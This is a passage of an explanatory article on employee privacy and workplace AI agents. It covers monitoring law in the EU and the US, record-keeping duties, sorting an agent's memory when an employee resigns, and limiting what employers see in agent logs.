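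Logs can also benefit workers. A Grok Bot normally acts as the signed-in member, which xAI presents as an advantage because every action can be traced to a named person. But if a sales manager's Bot posts something offensive in Slack while she is asleep, Slack's records will show her as the author. A log of the Bot's actions may be her best evidence that she didn't write the post. Claude Tag avoids this problem in shared channels by posting under its own name.

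### A chief executive asks Slackbot

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said on a podcast that he uses Slackbot to learn about his company. He asks it questions such as "What are my employees upset about?", according to Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations*.

A good manager might ask anyone that question, and Benioff's account doesn't show that Slackbot read private messages. If Slackbot keeps to his permissions, as Slack promises, the answers he gets should come from public channels and conversations he belongs to. Slack workspace owners and administrators can access private messages in other ways, as Entrepreneur points out, but that power is separate and predates Slackbot.

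Slackbot still changes how an employer can use ordinary messages. An employee who complains about the expenses system in a public channel expects her colleagues to read the message that morning and forget it. The chief executive could always have opened the channel, but he would never have read thousands of messages to find the unhappy ones. An assistant can find them for him under the same permissions, so the employee loses that practical protection. Much also depends on how he words his question. Asking "What do people dislike about the expenses system?" might lead to a better system, whereas asking "Who is unhappy with me?" is a request for a list of names.

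Salesforce reuses work chat in *Ask Slackbot*, a monthly advice column in which an employee's Slackbot answers readers by drawing on that employee's real Slack conversations. Those conversations include messages from colleagues, who presumably didn't write them for use in a column.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute warned that AI surveillance of employees in general has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". Walmart, Delta and Starbucks are among the companies that have used a firm called Aware to analyse staff messages, according to Entrepreneur. If employees expect this analysis, they will take their complaints elsewhere, and a manager who asks Slackbot about morale will get a falsely cheerful answer.

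### The law on monitoring

In Europe, an employer can't read everything just because it owns the equipment. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. The company fired him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

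The Court found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The judgment doesn't forbid monitoring, but it requires national courts to ask whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went and how many people saw the results, whether the employer had a good reason, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. They must also consider the consequences for the employee and the safeguards against abuse. An employer needs a stronger reason to read what someone wrote than to record when and to whom they wrote.

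The sales manager's company could therefore ban private use of its agent and still have no right to read what she told it about the clinic. The distinction between the content and the flow of messages is also a reason to prefer something like Action Recording to an inference hook that copies every prompt to the company's server. A hook may be lawful if it scans for outgoing customer data and keeps nothing else. If managers can browse what the hook collects, the company will struggle to justify collecting so much.

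Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring. Most rely on their legitimate interests, which justify only what is necessary. Consent is seldom a valid basis because few employees can safely refuse. The employer must also tell people what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep it.

Regulators have started to apply these duties to agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists profiling of users, excessive data retention and poorly separated memory among the threats. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* explains that the duty to inform covers the employees who use an agent as well as the people whose data it handles. The company would have to inform Dana, whose emails the agent reads, and the sales manager, whose instructions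 it stores.

In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says organisations are responsible for the agents they deploy. It warns against setting an agent's purposes too broadly and against concentrating personal information in assistants. It also considers a system poorly implemented if nobody can monitor or stop it, so an employer can't protect privacy simply by keeping no records. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is explicitly not formal guidance.

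US employers have much more freedom to monitor staff on their own systems, though some states limit it. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Federal labour law protects most employees when they discuss pay and conditions with each other, and an employer that spies on those discussions can break that law. An employer that asks Slackbot who is complaining could come close to breaking it.

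### When private use becomes work

The GDPR doesn't apply to someone who handles personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A parent whose agent stores the phone numbers of her son's friends therefore doesn't need a privacy notice. The company that runs the agent still has to comply.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the word "purely" in the exemption strictly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it ruled that a man's home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the street. The law's preamble describes exempt activities as having no connection to a professional or commercial activity.

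An agent that mixes roles doesn't fit this well. When the sales manager's private agent drafts a reply to Dana, it is doing her job, which is hardly a household activity. Her employer may then be responsible for that work if she was acting within her duties, even though it can't see the agent. If she kept the data for her own purposes, such as taking Dana's business to a new employer, she might be responsible herself. The sensible reading is that the exemption covers her family tasks but not her work tasks. But a single note may serve both, such as "Call Dana before Leo's swimming lesson on Tuesday", and how a court would treat that is uncertain.

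The AEPD's guidance doesn't settle this either. It excludes domestic use, though it notes that such use may also have legal implications. Someone who wants to stay clearly within the exemption should avoid using her home agent for anything involving customers.

### Business records in private chats

The law requires some employers to keep business messages. US securities rules require brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. In 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that its staff, including supervisors, had discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and that the firm had kept none of those messages. It agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $125 million. EU rules require investment firms to take reasonable steps to stop staff from handling client orders on private devices that the firm can't record.

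Personal agents make it easier for employees to leave business messages out of the firm's records, because several work by text message or WhatsApp. A broker who tells her private agent to "let the client know we can do Tuesday's price" may create a business record that her firm never receives. It isn't obvious whether her instruction to the agent also counts as a record. The firm's safest course is to provide an agent that writes only through archived channels and ban all others for client work.

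Most companies have to keep contracts and invoices for tax purposes, but they don't have to save every message. Once a US company expects a lawsuit, however, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. If Halden claims that an agent promised it 12% off, and the message is in an employee's private account, her employer might have to defend itself against the claim without a copy of the message.

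Record-keeping duties justify storing the message to the client in full, but not the whole conversation in which the broker told her agent that she would be late because of her scan.

### The sales manager resigns

In December the sales manager takes a job with a competitor. Over four months, her work agent has collected notes like these:

| Memory | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| Halden's finance director has to approve the renewal | Move it to the customer database, then delete it |
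| Leo swims on Tuesdays | Give her a copy if she wants one, then delete it |
| Dana's mother is ill, so don't chase her this week | Delete it |
| Not free on Thursdays at four | Delete it |

A rule that client facts stay with the company and family facts leave with the employee would handle the first two notes. The note about Dana's mother is both a client fact and a family fact, and neither the company nor its former employee has a good reason to keep it. It might be that nobody remembers whether the last note came from a customer call or the school.

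The products don't sort memories this way. Cursor's *Members, Roles, and Seat Types* explains that removing someone from a team ends her access to it but doesn't delete her account or its data. An Enterprise administrator can also delete her cloud computer or all her Grok Bot data, which removes the family's information along with Halden's.

Private and company use may share an account. According to Cursor's *Manage your team*, an individual Pro subscription ends automatically when its holder joins a company's team, which suggests that people bring their existing accounts into their employer's team. One cloud computer serves every team a person belongs to. If the sales manager joined with her private account, her employer could erase private files that are older than her job, or she could leave with customer files still on the computer. She should have used a new account for work. She may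 not be able to fix this alone, because people on a team seat have to ask an administrator or support to delete the account, according to Cursor's *Delete your Grok Bot account*.

ChatGPT and Claude tend to leave a departed employee's data with the employer. ChatGPT Business keeps her chats and files indefinitely, and an Enterprise customer can choose to do the same, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. Her projects pass to a workspace owner, but the conversations in them don't. According to Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed*, colleagues lose access to her chats, including those she shared, but the organisation's Primary Owner can still export them. An owner can also ask Anthropic to permanently delete the account and its data. In both products, she immediately loses access to her family's information, which her employer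 may keep for years.

The company should therefore first pause her agent's routines and let her sort its memory and move the client facts into the customer database. Then it can remove her from the team, end her sessions, and revoke her connectors and any personal API keys, the codes that let her own scripts use the service. Someone also needs to check the shared Bots she managed, because any secrets and files she added to them are available in every teammate's chat. After that, the company can delete what is left.

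When a company dismisses someone for stealing data, it should cut her access to the agent immediately rather than give her time alone with it first. Somebody outside her management line should then review the agent's memory, return what is private to her and pass on only what the business needs.

The company has less control if customer information is in an employee's private agent. It can revoke the agent's access to Slack and the customer database, but only she can delete what the agent remembers. Her duty of confidentiality probably covers the agent's notes as it covers a paper notebook. Inspecting the agent's whole memory would expose information about her family, so the company should instead ask her to search for its customers' names, delete what she finds and confirm this in writing. The company would have to rely on her honesty, as it would with a notebook.

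### How much should the employer see?

Employers have a strong security reason to see what agents do in their systems. In NewCore's test, only the gateway had a record of requests that the employees had never asked for. A company that can't see this activity can't stop a leak or tell a customer what happened.

The worker also has a strong case for privacy, because people tell an agent why they do things. The sales manager's calendar shows that she was out at two, but her conversations with the agent also reveal that she was having a scan and hasn't told her husband. Her employer decides her pay, so even a well-meaning manager shouldn't get that information by accident.

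These claims mostly concern different data, so they conflict less than they seem to. An employer needs to know what an agent did in company systems, but rarely what the employee told it. Three remedies are based on this difference.

Separate agents for work and private life are the best option, since they keep the scan from administrators as well as colleagues. But employees will accept this separation only if the company's agent is good enough. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* reports that the AEPD warns of staff who are "dazzled by its possibilities" and deploy agents outside company policy. If a company bans private agents and offers nothing useful instead, more of its staff will probably do this.

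Splitting the logs would help when one agent has to serve both employer and employee. The employer's log would cover company connectors, and the employee's would cover her own. In the Halden example, the company would see the agent open the notes, but only the sales manager would see it save them to her Drive, which is the step where a leak would happen. To address this, the company's log could record that data went to a private service without naming the service. An investigator could then ask her about it.

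An employer that wants to log AI use without recording content must decide carefully what counts as content. 1Password's *Data collection and privacy* describes a tool that monitors AI use on company devices through counts and metadata, and doesn't collect prompts, responses or even conversation titles. Cursor could similarly drop page titles from its action log, or keep only the name of the site. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes reports that show managers the broad types of task people use AI for across the workspace, without individual prompts or activity. Such reports can still identify someone in a small group. If a team of four has one conversation about parental leave, everyone can guess whose it was. Cursor's *Usage Analytics* describes a feature that also classifies sessions by type of work. It is on by default for Enterprise customers, so employers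 should at least tell staff that it exists.

None of this would show what the agent wrote to Dana about the 12%, so an employer sometimes has to read content. It should start with the email in the company's mailbox and open the agent's conversation only if the email doesn't settle the question. Two people should have to agree to that, one of them from outside the employee's management line, and they should tell the employee unless that would let her destroy evidence. If they come across the clinic's letter while looking for the discount, they should close it and leave it out of their notes.
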